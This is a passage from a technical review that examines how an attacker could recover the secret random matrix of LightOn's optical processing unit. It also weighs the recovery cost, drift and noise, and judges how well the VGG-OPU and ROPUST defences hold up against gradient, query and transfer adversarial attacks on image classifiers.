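Subtracting each line from the next gives u₂ = 1 − 2i and u₃ = −2 + 2i, which completes the row. The attacker can now predict the reading for the pattern 101 without ever having displayed it. The field is (1 + 2i) + (−2 + 2i) = −1 + 4i, so the camera will read 17.

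Gupta and colleagues use more than the minimum of N probes so that least squares can again reduce the effect of errors. General methods for solving these equations become slow with thousands of inputs, so they speed up the calculation by choosing probes with a regular structure.

Their probes form circulant matrices, in which each column is the previous one shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. For example, the pattern 1101 gives the probes 1101, 1110, 0111 and 1011. The fields from such a set of probes are in effect a convolution of the row with the pattern, and the Fourier transform turns a convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication. The attacker can therefore recover the row by transforming the list of fields, dividing it by the transform of the pattern and transforming the result back. This takes very little computation with the fast Fourier transform, a standard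 algorithm.

Some patterns don't work. Shifting 1010 gives only two different probes, which can't determine four unknowns, and its Fourier transform contains zeros, so the division fails. Gupta and colleagues draw their patterns at random. They place two circulant matrices side by side, get an estimate of the row from each, and average the two.

### What remains unknown about each row

In the example, the attacker chose arbitrarily which direction to put A in and which side to put B on. Distance measurements could not have settled either choice, because rotating or flipping a set of points does not change the distances between them. Rotating the points by an angle θ multiplies every field by the complex number e^{iθ}, which has magnitude one. Flipping them replaces every field with its complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part.

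These choices carry over from the anchors to the recovered row. The attacker recovers either e^{iθ}u or e^{iθ}ū, where ū is the row u with all its entries conjugated, but does not know which one or the value of θ. Both θ and the conjugation can differ from row to row.

A copy of the layer works just as well with the altered rows. Because the layer's inputs are real numbers, the changes only rotate or conjugate each field, without changing its magnitude. Multiplying the example row by i gives (−2 + i, 2 + i, −2 − 2i). The field for the pattern 101 becomes −4 − i, but the reading is still 17. The recovered matrix therefore meets the definition of exact extraction, apart from measurement error. The rate at which a reading changes with each input, 2 Re(ūₙz), also stays the same, so the ambiguity doesn't hinder an attacker who needs gradients.

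Any row that reproduces every binary reading is the true row up to a constant phase and conjugation, both of which are harmless. *Conjugate Phase Retrieval on C^M by real vectors* (Evans and Lai, 2017) proves that two rows with the same values of Re(uᵢūⱼ) for every pair of entries can differ only in these two ways. These values are the coefficients of the products xᵢxⱼ in the layer's formula. The binary readings determine them all, because switching on one input gives |uᵢ|² and switching on two together then gives the coefficient for the pair.

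Evans and Lai also showed that, for N of at least 4, almost any choice of 4N − 6 real-valued probes is enough to determine a row to this extent. Their proof doesn't guarantee the same for probes made only of zeros and ones. It also shows that no set of real-valued probes, however large, can distinguish a row from its conjugate.

The phases between rows matter in other uses of the matrix. Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient reference-less transmission matrix retrieval for a multimode fiber*, wanted to focus light at different depths beyond the end of an optical fibre. With the wrong phases between rows, they could form a sharp spot in the plane where they had measured, but the spot broke up at other depths. They recovered the missing phases from 50 extra images taken slightly out of focus. An attacker copying an OPU layer can skip this step, because the layer's camera records only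 intensities in a single plane.

### Adjustments for real hardware

The micromirrors can display 0 and 1 but not −1, so the device can show the difference between two inputs only if every position that is on in the smaller input is also on in the larger one. The example patterns 100, 110 and 111 satisfy this condition because each pattern after the first turns on one more position and leaves the others unchanged.

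Gupta and colleagues build their anchors in the same nested way. Each new anchor switches on every position that any probe or earlier anchor uses, plus a random 15% of the remaining positions. Recovering uₙ requires a probe in which input n is on, so recovering every uₙ requires probes that together cover all N inputs. But then the first anchor already has every position on, and the method cannot produce a different second anchor.

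They solve this by running the method twice. Each run reserves some inputs for the anchors, keeps them off in every probe, and recovers the columns of U for the other inputs. With 4,096 inputs, each run's probes use 3,072 and leave 1,024 for the anchors. The second run reserves a different set, so together the two runs cover the whole matrix. Each run has its own arbitrary phases and conjugations, so the researchers rotate and conjugate the rows of one result until the many columns that appear in both results agree.

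Successive nested anchors become more alike as more are added. If each anchor switches on 15% of the reserved inputs that are still off, about 200 of the 1,024 remain off after ten anchors, and the next anchor switches on only about 30 more. The difference between these two anchors involves less than one hundredth as many inputs as are lit in the anchors themselves, so its reading is on average less than one hundredth as bright. Switching on a larger share each time would make the differences brighter but use up the reserved inputs sooner. This trade-off limits how many anchors an attacker can use.

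The camera is unreliable below a certain light intensity. Gupta and colleagues measured this limit by projecting an entirely dark input several times and recording the camera's readings. They found a threshold of 6 and discarded readings that did not exceed it. Very bright light also causes errors, because the camera records any value above its maximum of 255 as 255. They adjusted the exposure to prevent this, but a shorter exposure pushes more readings below the threshold.

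Additional anchors compensate for rounding and discarded readings. The researchers derive an error bound that shrinks as 1/√(pK), where K is the number of anchors and p is the proportion of readings above the threshold, so quadrupling the number of anchors would halve the bound. They also improve the estimated positions by gradient descent, moving the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch with the measured distances. In simulations, the recovered magnitudes were more accurate than the camera's individual 8-bit readings because each point appears in several measurements.

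An attacker can check the result without knowing the true matrix. Gupta and colleagues recovered the fields for two inputs and for their sum, then tested whether the first two fields added up to the third. On the real OPU, the discrepancy shrank as they added anchors. A simpler check is to compare predicted and actual camera readings for inputs not used in the recovery.

### Solving quadratic equations instead

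Earlier methods displayed a series of inputs and searched directly for a row that would explain the readings, without first locating points. Each reading gives a quadratic equation because the layer's formula contains products of the unknown entries.

Drémeau, Liutkus and colleagues (2015) tested this approach in *Reference-less measurement of the transmission matrix of a highly scattering material*, using equipment much like the OPU, with binary micromirrors, a layer of white paint about 100 micrometres thick and a camera that recorded only intensity. They displayed 6,000 random patterns with half of the 900 inputs switched on. They estimated 50 rows from part of the data and used them to predict the remaining readings.

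Gerchberg–Saxton, the oldest of the four algorithms compared, starts by guessing the missing phases. Combining these with the measured magnitudes gives complex fields, from which linear least squares estimates the matrix row. The algorithm then uses this row to calculate new fields, keeps their phases, replaces their magnitudes with the measured ones, and repeats the process. It can settle on a wrong answer that small changes do not improve.

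With at least three readings per unknown entry, a Bayesian algorithm called prVBEM gave the best predictions. It treats the phases and the measurement noise as random variables and estimates their probable values together with the row. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the actual measurements. Six years before LightOn proposed its defence, researchers had therefore shown that binary inputs and intensity readings were enough to estimate such a matrix well.

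The quadratic equations can also be made linear by treating each product Re(uᵢūⱼ) as a separate unknown. This removes the search for phases but raises the number of unknowns per row from N to N(N + 1)/2. Numerical interferometry keeps the number of unknowns at N and still solves only linear equations, but the device has to display every probe several times, once alone and once with each anchor. On LightOn's hardware, Gupta and colleagues used this method to cut the calculation from hours to minutes.

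### Measuring phase with a reference beam

An attacker with physical possession can use interferometry instead. Popoff, Lerosey and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring the Transmission Matrix in Optics*, did this for an opaque layer of zinc oxide, using a liquid-crystal device that can shift the phase of light instead of only blocking it. Let s be the reference field at a pixel and k the matrix entry for one input. The researchers recorded the intensity four times, shifting the input's phase by a quarter of a cycle each time, and combined the readings:

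(I₀ − I₁₈₀)/4 + i(I₂₇₀ − I₉₀)/4 = s̄k

The subscripts give the phase shift in degrees. The subtractions cancel the brightness of the reference and the input, leaving only the interference between them. This method takes four exposures per input and requires no search or distance calculation.

A separate reference beam must stay stable to within a small fraction of a wavelength, so Popoff and colleagues sent the reference through the same material. They changed only 65% of the illuminated area and kept the rest constant as the reference. The reference therefore becomes speckle too, and each row of the recovered matrix is multiplied by the unknown value of s̄ at the corresponding pixel. An attacker copying an intensity-only layer can ignore the phase of s̄ but needs its magnitude, which they can measure by displaying the constant part alone. Pixels where the reference is dark give hardly any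 information.

### Methods published since 2023

Zhong and colleagues returned to the quadratic equations but chose inputs that made them faster to solve. They multiplied the columns of a Fourier matrix by random phases, so that the fast Fourier transform could perform most of the computation in each step of the search. On the same matrix, this was about 1,200 times faster than their algorithm without the transform. In simulation, most rows had large errors with three sets of probes, but the errors were negligible with seven or more.

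The laboratory test measured how well the matrix recovered from intensities could be used to focus light through the fibre. On average, 64% of the light's measured energy landed in the intended spot, compared with 65.1% for a matrix obtained by holography, which uses a separate reference beam. A method based only on intensities can therefore be nearly as accurate as measuring phase directly.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *High-fidelity near-diffraction-limited projection through scattering with reference-less transmission matrix*, reported sharper projected images than conventional reference-beam methods produce. But they also used optimisation to calculate the patterns they projected, so the improvement may not come entirely from a more accurate matrix.

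Maestre Morote, Mounaix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Broadband Control of Light through Complex Media* that searches of this kind are sensitive to noise and to the starting guess, and may not reach the true matrix. They instead display every input mode (a basic pattern of light in the fibre) alone and every pair of modes at four relative phases. This covers all possible interference between inputs, so the row can be calculated directly, without relying on a single reference that could leave a pixel dark.

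The method requires 2N² − N patterns, or 352,380 for a fibre with 420 modes, which took about 54 hours on the researchers' slow light modulator. To compare the method with holography, they used the matrix from each to produce chosen light fields. Holography did better for most targets when they compared both phase and intensity, but the new method did better when they compared intensity alone, which is all that an OPU's camera records.

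Reference-based measurement has also become more practical. *Focusing through coupled multimode fibers for miniaturized single-atom tweezer arrays* (2026) uses one fixed grating on the micromirror chip as the reference for all the others, without a separate reference beam. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026), a measurement with an external reference beam used about 7,500 input patterns and covered about 173,000 output positions. The measurement and all later calculations took several minutes.

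All these recent fibre experiments control the phase of the incoming light. Micromirrors can do this indirectly by displaying fine gratings, but this usually requires extra optics to select the right part of the reflected beam. Someone with an OPU on a laboratory bench could add these optics, but an intruder who controls only the host computer couldn't, and would have to use a method that works with plain on/off inputs, such as numerical interferometry or the algorithms that Drémeau and colleagues tested.

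## How recovery cost grows with the size of the layer

Cappelli and colleagues argue that recovering U soon becomes impractical as the layer grows. Recovery requires camera exposures, computation, storage and extra work to reduce errors. These requirements grow at different rates with the number of inputs, N, and the number of outputs, M.

### Exposures, computation and storage

In numerical interferometry, the device displays each probe once for every anchor, counting the dark input as an anchor. The method runs twice, so with P probes per run and S anchors the attacker needs about

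2PS exposures

plus a few hundred to locate the anchors. For layers with up to 4,096 inputs, Gupta and colleagues used 20 anchors and 1.5N probes, which makes 60 exposures per input. For their largest layer they used 15 anchors and about 1.03N probes, or 31 exposures per input. The number of outputs makes no difference.

An attacker could use fewer exposures, because three anchors are enough to locate a point and most of the exposures serve to reduce errors. Zhong and colleagues needed only seven or eight exposures per input, although their equipment could also control the phase of the incoming light. According to *LightOn Optical Processing Unit*, an interferometric measurement can remove the squaring, so that the device returns Ux itself. In *Linear Optical Random Projections Without Holography*, Ohana, Hesslow and colleagues (2023) obtained linear projections without interferometry, using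 a "computationally trivial" combination of several intensity measurements. All these methods still need a number of exposures proportional to N.

The attacker repeats the same calculation for each of the M rows. For one row, locating the probes takes work proportional to SN, and the fast Fourier transform then takes work proportional to N log N. With a fixed number of anchors, the total work grows as MN log N. Without the Fourier transform, part of the calculation would grow as MN².

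The recovered matrix has MN entries of 8 bytes each, so it takes 8MN bytes. The camera readings take more space, because each entry requires 31 to 60 one-byte readings.

If the owner doubles both N and M, the attacker needs twice as many exposures, four times as much storage, and slightly more than four times as much computation. All three grow polynomially, whereas the work of searching for a cryptographic key grows exponentially.

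### Timings on a real device

Gupta and colleagues timed the recovery of eight matrices from an OPU that LightOn made available through its cloud service:

| Inputs (N) | Outputs (M) | M/N | Time (minutes) | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 32 | 0.97 | 10.2% |
| 1,024 | 65,536 | 64 | 2.05 | 7.8% |
| 1,024 | 131,072 | 128 | 4.01 | 6.2% |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | 6.15 | 21.5% |
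| 4,096 | 131,072 | 32 | 11.69 | 15.3% |
| 4,096 | 262,144 | 64 | 24.14 | 12.0% |
| 9,216 | 147,456 | 16 | 31.36 | 25.8% |
| 16,384 | 196,608 | 12 | 71.97 | 32.0% |

The times seem to cover only computation, because for a given N they are almost exactly proportional to M. If they included exposures, which take the same time whatever M is, they would also contain a constant term.

Recovery took between 1.3 and 1.8 microseconds per matrix entry, with the highest values for the smallest layers. Because of the logarithm in MN log N, the time per entry should rise slightly as N grows, but the measurements show no such increase. One likely reason is that the researchers used fewer probes per input, and eventually fewer anchors, on the larger layers.

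Better algorithms have quickly reduced the computing time and number of measurements needed for recovery. According to Gupta and colleagues, a 2016 algorithm would have needed days for a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 65,536 outputs. In 2019 another group reported doing it in under five hours. When Gupta and colleagues ran that group's code on their own system, it took about 200 minutes, compared with about six for their method. To offset that speedup, an owner would have to give the layer five to six times as many inputs and outputs. In *Single-step transmission matrix retrieval for fast imaging through multi-mode fibers*, Ancora, Dominici and colleagues (2021) then cut the tens of repetitions in another family of algorithms to one and also needed fewer measurements.

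### What the 32% error measures

The last column of the table is not the error of the matrix entries. Gupta and colleagues did not know the true U, so they tested each recovered matrix by using it for imaging. They displayed an image, recorded its speckle, and calculated from the speckle and the matrix which image had produced it. The error is

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

where x is the displayed image, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared magnitudes. Mistakes in the matrix increase this error, but so do the camera's rounding of the image's speckle and any failure of the reconstruction algorithm to find the best image.

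Quadrupling the number of outputs, M, cut the image error from 10.2% to 6.2% with 1,024 inputs and from 21.5% to 12.0% with 4,096. The method recovers every row separately, so additional rows can't make the existing ones more accurate. The improvement comes from the imaging step, where more outputs give more readings of the same image and their errors partly cancel. Averaging independent errors would have halved the image error, which is close to what happened.

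The 32.0% error came from the layer with the most inputs, but that layer also had the fewest outputs, probes and anchors for its size, so size alone can't explain the error. The fairest comparison is between the layers with 1,024 and 4,096 inputs at M/N = 32, which had the same number of anchors and the same number of probes per input. The error rose from 10.2% to 15.3%, so recovery seems to become less accurate as the layer grows, at least over this range.

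Cappelli and colleagues give the same two numbers, 32.0% and 72 minutes, for a layer of about this size, but they present the 32.0% as the error of the retrieved matrix. The experiment doesn't determine whether the matrix entries are more or less accurate than that. They could be more accurate, since the imaging step adds errors of its own, or less accurate, since some of the matrix errors average out with twelve readings for each unknown in the image.

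The paper also says that reducing the error to 8.0% would take 19 hours. This figure appears to be calculated. The researchers assume that the time grows with the inverse square of the error, so reducing the error from 32% to a quarter of that would take 16 times 72 minutes, or 19.2 hours. The assumption is reasonable because the error bound of Gupta and colleagues follows the same rule as the attacker adds anchors, and averaging independent repetitions of the whole recovery would have a similar effect. But no published experiment shows a matrix of this size recovered to 8% error.

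The abstract's claim is stronger, that the parameters are "impossible to retrieve with sufficient precision for large enough dimensions". The image errors don't establish this, and the inverse-square rule is evidence against it, because under that rule an attacker can get more precision by spending more time. Each halving of the error quadruples the work, but an attacker copying the layer has no use for more precision than the device itself delivers in 8-bit readings that vary slightly from one exposure to the next.

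In the ROPUST paper, Cappelli and colleagues argue instead that retrieval methods look for a matrix that reproduces the outputs, which may not be the one inside the device. Exact extraction only requires the right outputs, so this mismatch doesn't protect the layer from copying. It could still matter to an attacker who needs accurate gradients.

Results from optical fibres also suggest that intensity measurements can be precise for large matrices. Zhong and colleagues came close to the results of holography in an experiment with 8,192 inputs, half as many as the largest layer in the table. In a simulation with 9,216 outputs, their algorithm recovered the whole matrix in 376 seconds on 32 processor cores, with negligible error. The simulated readings had no noise, however, so this result doesn't show how accurate the recovery would be with a real camera.

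### Three sizes compared

The table below applies these rules to the layer LightOn tested against white-box attacks, the largest layer Gupta and colleagues recovered, and a layer with a million inputs and a million outputs. The second computing time was measured, and the other two are extrapolated from the smallest and largest layers in the previous table, assuming that computing time grows in proportion to MN log N. Exposure times assume 1,900 exposures per second, the rate LightOn gives for the OPU it sold in 2021.

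| | Tested defence | Largest measured recovery | Largest layer argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs × outputs | 512 × 8,000 | 16,384 × 196,608 | 1 million × 1 million |
| Matrix entries | 4.1 million | 3.2 billion | 1 trillion |
| Exposures | 31,000 | 507,000 | 31 million |
| Exposure time | 16 seconds | 4.4 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Camera readings | 250 megabytes | 100 gigabytes | 31 terabytes |
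| Size of the matrix | 33 megabytes | 26 gigabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Computing time on one server | About 6 seconds | 72 minutes | About 22 days |

Recovering the layer in the white-box tests would take less than half a minute, even if fixed overheads make the six-second estimate somewhat too low. The 31,000 exposures are fewer than the owner needs for a single pass through the CIFAR-10 training images. At this size, the time and exposures needed for recovery offer practically no protection from someone with device access.

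Laboratories measure matrices of this size as a preliminary step. *Largest eigenvalue statistics of wavefront shaping in complex scattering media* (2025), for example, measured one with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or 4.2 million entries. The measurement used interferometry, so the method suits an attacker who physically has the device better than one who has only broken into the host computer.

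The figure of 22 days for the largest layer is much less certain. It is extrapolated from the measurements to a matrix with about 300 times as many entries, and it depends on the server supplying data fast enough. If the time per entry stayed at 1.3 microseconds, as the measurements suggest, the calculation would take about 16 days.

As the number of inputs grows about 2,000-fold from the first column to the last, exposures grow 1,000-fold and computation grows about 300,000-fold. A cipher's designer could increase the work of a key search about 1,000-fold by adding 10 bits to the key, or about 300,000-fold by adding 18.

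Enlarging the optical layer adds almost no processing time for the owner, because a pass through the OPU takes the same time whatever the size of the data, according to LightOn's engineers. But the digital layers around it grow. With 512 features from the convolutional layers and a million optical inputs, the fully connected layer before the OPU would need 512 million weights, compared with about 15 million in the convolutional part of VGG-16.

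Nobody has shown that the defence works at that size. The largest matrix in the cost argument has roughly 240,000 times as many entries as the one in the white-box robustness tests, and Cappelli and colleagues leave the effect of input and output size on robustness to future work.

### Limits of memory and calibration

An attacker can recover a very large matrix without holding all of it in working memory, because each row is a separate problem. For a layer with a million inputs, one row involves about 31 megabytes of camera readings and produces 8 megabytes of results, so an ordinary laptop can process the rows one at a time. Cappelli and colleagues, by contrast, call memory the main constraint on recovering very large matrices.

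The camera delivers readings for all the rows at once, so the attacker has to save 31 terabytes before sorting them by row. A few large hard disks can hold that. The attacker could also repeat the exposures ten times and save a different tenth of the pixels each time, which would reduce the storage for readings to about 3 terabytes but increase the exposure time to 45 hours. The probes need very little storage, because a computer can generate each circulant matrix from a single pattern.

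Separate rows also make the computation easy to divide among machines. A hundred servers could in principle finish 22 days of work in a little over five hours. Cappelli and colleagues found that moving the algorithm to a graphics processor made only a marginal difference to its speed, but an attacker could still use more machines.

The volume of data is a bigger problem for a remote intruder. Sending 31 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes almost three days. The intruder could instead do the computation on the compromised host, but it could run for weeks and the owner might notice.

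Cappelli and colleagues describe a second limit, on calibration, that does not follow from the device's maximum input size. They write that recovering a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns means projecting a calibration matrix with 100,000 rows or columns, and that because the device accepts at most a million inputs, this restricts the precision available for larger layers. The figure of 100,000 is about right, since 60 exposures per input make 60,000 for a layer with 1,000 inputs. But the maximum of a million applies to the length of each pattern, not to how many patterns the attacker can show. The device displays the calibration patterns one after another, and each is only 1,000 bits long.

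The limited number of usable anchors restricts the attacker, but a larger layer helps the attacker here. Gupta and colleagues point out that good anchors are easier to construct when N is large.

### Limits of noise and drift

More computers can't remove errors in the measurements. *Signal processing with optical quadratic random sketches* (2022) reports that an OPU's results vary between repeated calls, and that its exposure is set so that fewer than 1% of pixels reach the maximum reading of 255. With random speckle, this implies an average reading of at most about 55. If half of the N inputs are on, switching one changes a typical reading by a fraction 2/√N. That is about five levels with 512 inputs, slightly less than one with 16,384 and about a tenth of one with a million.

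In the largest layer, a single input's effect therefore disappears in the rounding of any one exposure. The attacker can still estimate it by averaging many exposures. The effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the number of probes grows in proportion to N, and averaging over them reduces random error by a factor that grows with √N, so the random error stays the same size relative to the effect. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors, which affect every exposure in the same way. A reference beam doesn't avoid the problem of weak light, because it takes part of the available light. Maestre Morote and colleagues warn that detector noise can then make accurate recovery impossible.

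Drift is a more serious obstacle for large layers. If temperature or movement changes the scattering during the measurement, the readings no longer belong to one matrix. *Complex wavefront engineering with disorder-engineered metasurfaces* (2017) estimates that measuring a matrix with 10 trillion entries would take more than 24 hours, while white paint stays stable for only several hours. That matrix is ten times larger than the trillion-entry one, and the estimate assumes a camera that reads pixels at about a quarter of the rate assumed above for an OPU.

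Other groups measured how quickly such systems change:

| Set-up | Stability |
|---|---|
| Scattering material and optical fibre, 2018 | Correlation above 0.98 for more than six hours |
| Optical fibre, 2020 | Average pixel variation of 4.6% over 30 minutes and 5.5% over an hour, including noise |
| Optical fibre with stabilised power, 2022 | Average correlation of 99.9% over 14 hours |

The first row comes from *Turning Optical Complex Media into Universal Reconfigurable Linear Operators by Wavefront Shaping* (Matthès, del Hougne and colleagues, 2018), the second from *Scalable Optical Learning Operator* (2020) and the third from *Programming Nonlinear Propagation for Efficient Optical Learning Machines* (2022). None of these set-ups was an OPU, so they give only a rough idea of how stable an OPU is. For ordinary speckle, even a correlation of 0.98 between two intensity patterns corresponds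 to a difference of about 14% between the underlying fields.

Drift hardly matters for the two smaller layers, whose exposures take seconds or minutes. The largest layer takes 4.5 hours, which is close to the time over which white paint may change. Reducing the error to a quarter would take 16 times as many exposures, or about three days. Faster hardware would help, since Saade and colleagues note that micromirrors can switch 20,000 times a second, but the camera and the data connection would have to match that speed. The case for limited precision is therefore strongest when the layer is very large and the attacker needs an accurate matrix.

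*Kernel computations from large-scale random features obtained by Optical Processing Units* (2019) stresses that the owner needs stability too, but a more stable device gives an attacker more time to measure it. If the owner accepts the drift and regularly retrains the final layer, the drift acts like slowly replacing the matrix with a new random one.

The hardware's maximum size also limits the defender. LightOn's 2021 device accepted up to a million inputs and returned up to two million outputs. Using all the outputs would double the 22 days of computation without requiring more exposures. After that, the defender would need a new device to make recovery harder.

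## Attacking the network when the matrix is unknown or roughly known

An attacker who wants adversarial examples doesn't need a perfect copy of U. A gradient attack takes many small steps, and each one only has to raise the loss a little. LightOn's defence therefore depends on how accurately the attacker must estimate U and how long that takes.

### Projected gradient descent step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a natural image and repeats one update:

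xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + η sign(∇L(xₜ))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount η. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/256, a pixel that starts at 0.500 must stay between 0.469 and 0.531. The single-step version is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

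The attack tolerates a lot of error in the attacker's gradient. If 60% of the signs are right and the mistakes are spread evenly, a small step still raises the loss by about a fifth as much as a perfect step would. The attacker can make up the difference with more steps, as long as their gradient is correlated with the true one.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

By 2018 many researchers had proposed defences that seemed to withstand attacks of this kind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them only made the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, which still existed. Some used steps with no slope, some added randomness, and others chained so many calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.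 The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that the original papers had set for an attacker.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for layers without a usable slope. The attacker runs the image forward through the real network, including that layer. On the way back, the attacker replaces the layer with a smooth function that behaves similarly and uses that function's slope. For example, if the layer only removes noise, its output is nearly equal to its input, so the attacker can compute the slope as if the layer did nothing.

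One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero. Combined with adversarial training, this defence kept 80% accuracy against its designers' own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps on the backward pass, which cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

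BPDA works only if the substitute resembles the layer it replaces. In an OPU network, the binary step is easy to approximate with tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The random projection is harder to approximate, because an attacker who has not measured U has nothing to base a substitute on. Cappelli and colleagues argue that hiding parameters is therefore a stronger defence than hiding gradients.

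### White-box tests of the first design

To test this, the LightOn researchers ran two 50-step PGD attacks on VGG-OPU. One bypassed the optical layer with DFA, as in training. The other used BPDA, replacing the binary step with tanh and U with a new random matrix.

Under attack, the defended network, VGG-OPU, was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary VGG-16. At the largest perturbations, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while VGG-OPU did better than random guessing. BPDA was no more effective than the DFA attack.

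The attacker had exact gradients for VGG-16 but only poor ones for VGG-OPU, so the 20 to 40 points could come from a more robust network, a weaker attack or both.

BPDA with an unrelated random matrix also uses no knowledge of the device, so it represents an attacker who has stolen the digital weights but has taken no measurements of the optical layer. Two gradients can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.04 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Such a substitute doesn't meet the condition that Athalye and colleagues set for BPDA, so its failure is unsurprising.

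Even this thief may have a better option, which neither LightOn paper tests. Everything after the binary step depends only on the 512 bits that enter the OPU. The thief could use the stolen layers to calculate the bits for a picture from another class, then use PGD to change the original picture until it produces the same bits. If all 512 match, the network must give both pictures the same answer, whatever U is. A partial match might be enough, since the classifier has to tolerate some variation within a class. How well this would work depends on how far small pixel changes can move the features, so it would probably be harder against adversarially trained convolutional layers.

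### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker with query access doesn't calculate gradients through the network. Cappelli and colleagues tried three such attacks, only on images that the network had classified correctly, allowing 15,000 queries per image and a maximum change of 8/256 per pixel.

The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image many times, recording the loss each time and averaging the noise patterns, with more weight on those that raised the loss. At 50 queries per estimate, the budget allows 300 estimates. The "bandits" attack improves on this by assuming that neighbouring pixels and successive steps have similar gradients. The "parsimonious" attack searches for the best combination of raising or lowering each block of pixels by the full ε, without estimating a gradient.

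The parsimonious attack was by far the strongest. It fooled the undefended network on every image in both datasets, but the defended one on only 70% of images in CIFAR-10 and 76% in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate of NES by 5 percentage points and that of bandits by 10. On CIFAR-100, it reduced both by only about 1 point.

These are real improvements, but an attacker who knows nothing about the network still succeeds on at least seven images in ten. A finer search might raise that share. The researchers ran the parsimonious attack with blocks that started at 4 × 4 pixels, one round of local search and no hierarchical evaluation, the step that moves on to finer blocks. The budget was large enough for success rates to level off with these settings.

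These attacks never use the network's parameters, so none of this protection can come from the secrecy of U. To find the cause, Cappelli and colleagues added the binary step and the random projection, separately and together, to a network trained with DFA. The table shows how much each addition lowered the attacker's success rate.

| Added to the network | Bandits attack | Parsimonious attack |
|---|---|---|
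| Binary step | About 5 points | 20 points |
| Random projection | About 5 points | Almost nothing |
| Both | 20 points | 40 points |

This is probably because the binary step makes the loss jump instead of changing smoothly, which makes any search harder. The reductions are larger than in the main tests, possibly because the layer had a different size. These tests used a simulated OPU, so an owner who only wants protection against query attacks would not need optics.

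### Attacks carried over from another network

For the transfer attacks, Cappelli and colleagues made the adversarial examples with PGD on an ordinary VGG-16. VGG-OPU was 15 to 45 percentage points more accurate than the undefended target on CIFAR-10, and 3 to 10 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, counting only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack.

Again, the secret matrix wasn't responsible for the robustness. A network trained with DFA but without an optical layer was more robust to transfer attacks than one with both. Adding the random projection alone reduced robustness, and putting the binary step before it restored some of it. The full defence stayed robust only when the researchers first trained the convolutional layers with DFA in an ordinary network and then fitted a classifier containing the OPU.

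They suggest that networks learn different features with DFA than with backpropagation, so attacks designed for one kind of feature work poorly on the other. If so, an attacker could also train their own network with DFA, since the method is public. The reported tests don't include such an attacker, and the protection might be much weaker against one.

### ROPUST under a standard set of attacks

Cappelli and colleagues used AutoAttack to test ROPUST, their later design for networks that have already had adversarial training. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. It runs each attack only on the images for which the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable were much less accurate when AutoAttack's designers tested them this way.

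Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They differ in the loss they use. An ordinary loss can fail when a network is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of the right class to exactly 1, because the output error is then zero and there is no gradient to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that this happened with ordinary networks trained on images from voting ballots, and that a loss based on the differences between raw scores avoided the problem. AutoAttack's second attack uses a loss of that kind. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

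All nine networks from the RobustBench collection became more robust when the researchers replaced the networks' classifiers with ROPUST. They were also more robust to adversarial examples made on the original network with exact gradients. This is a harder test than the earlier transfer attack, because the original network and its ROPUST version have identical convolutional layers. However, examples designed for the old classifier may not fool the new one.

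For the gradient attacks, the researchers again replaced U with an unrelated random matrix on the backward pass. They didn't use the DFA attack, because earlier work had found that methods that ignore the network's actual weights on the backward pass produce weak adversarial examples. But BPDA with an unrelated matrix has the same weakness, and the DFA attack at least uses a matrix that the network adapted to during training and that a thief would find among the stolen files. The first paper had found BPDA no better than DFA, so leaving out the DFA attack could have made ROPUST look stronger.

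### Which parts of ROPUST matter

To find the source of the improvement, Cappelli and colleagues removed parts of the defence from one of the nine networks, one at a time, in simulation. Robustness to the gradient attack dropped sharply either when they let the attacker use the true U or when they replaced DFA with ordinary backpropagation, which also required removing the binary step. Removing the binary step alone, or the camera's squaring, made no difference.

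Keeping U secret therefore contributes to robustness here, unlike in the query and transfer tests. If attackers learn U, the network loses much of this benefit, even though the layers trained with DFA stay in place. The squaring helps only indirectly, by making U harder to recover.

ROPUST resisted the Square attack better than the original network did, and it kept this advantage when the researchers removed any single part. They then retrained the original type of classifier from scratch on unaltered images. This also improved resistance to Square, without an optical layer, DFA or any secret. The researchers couldn't explain the effect and called for further study. Until someone explains it, a fair comparison needs a baseline network with an ordinary retrained classifier.

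### A model of partial knowledge

ROPUST's designers also considered an attacker who has recovered part of U. Running a full recovery for every case would have taken too much computing, so they constructed the attacker's estimate U′ directly from the true matrix:

U′ = αU ⊙ M + (1 − α)R

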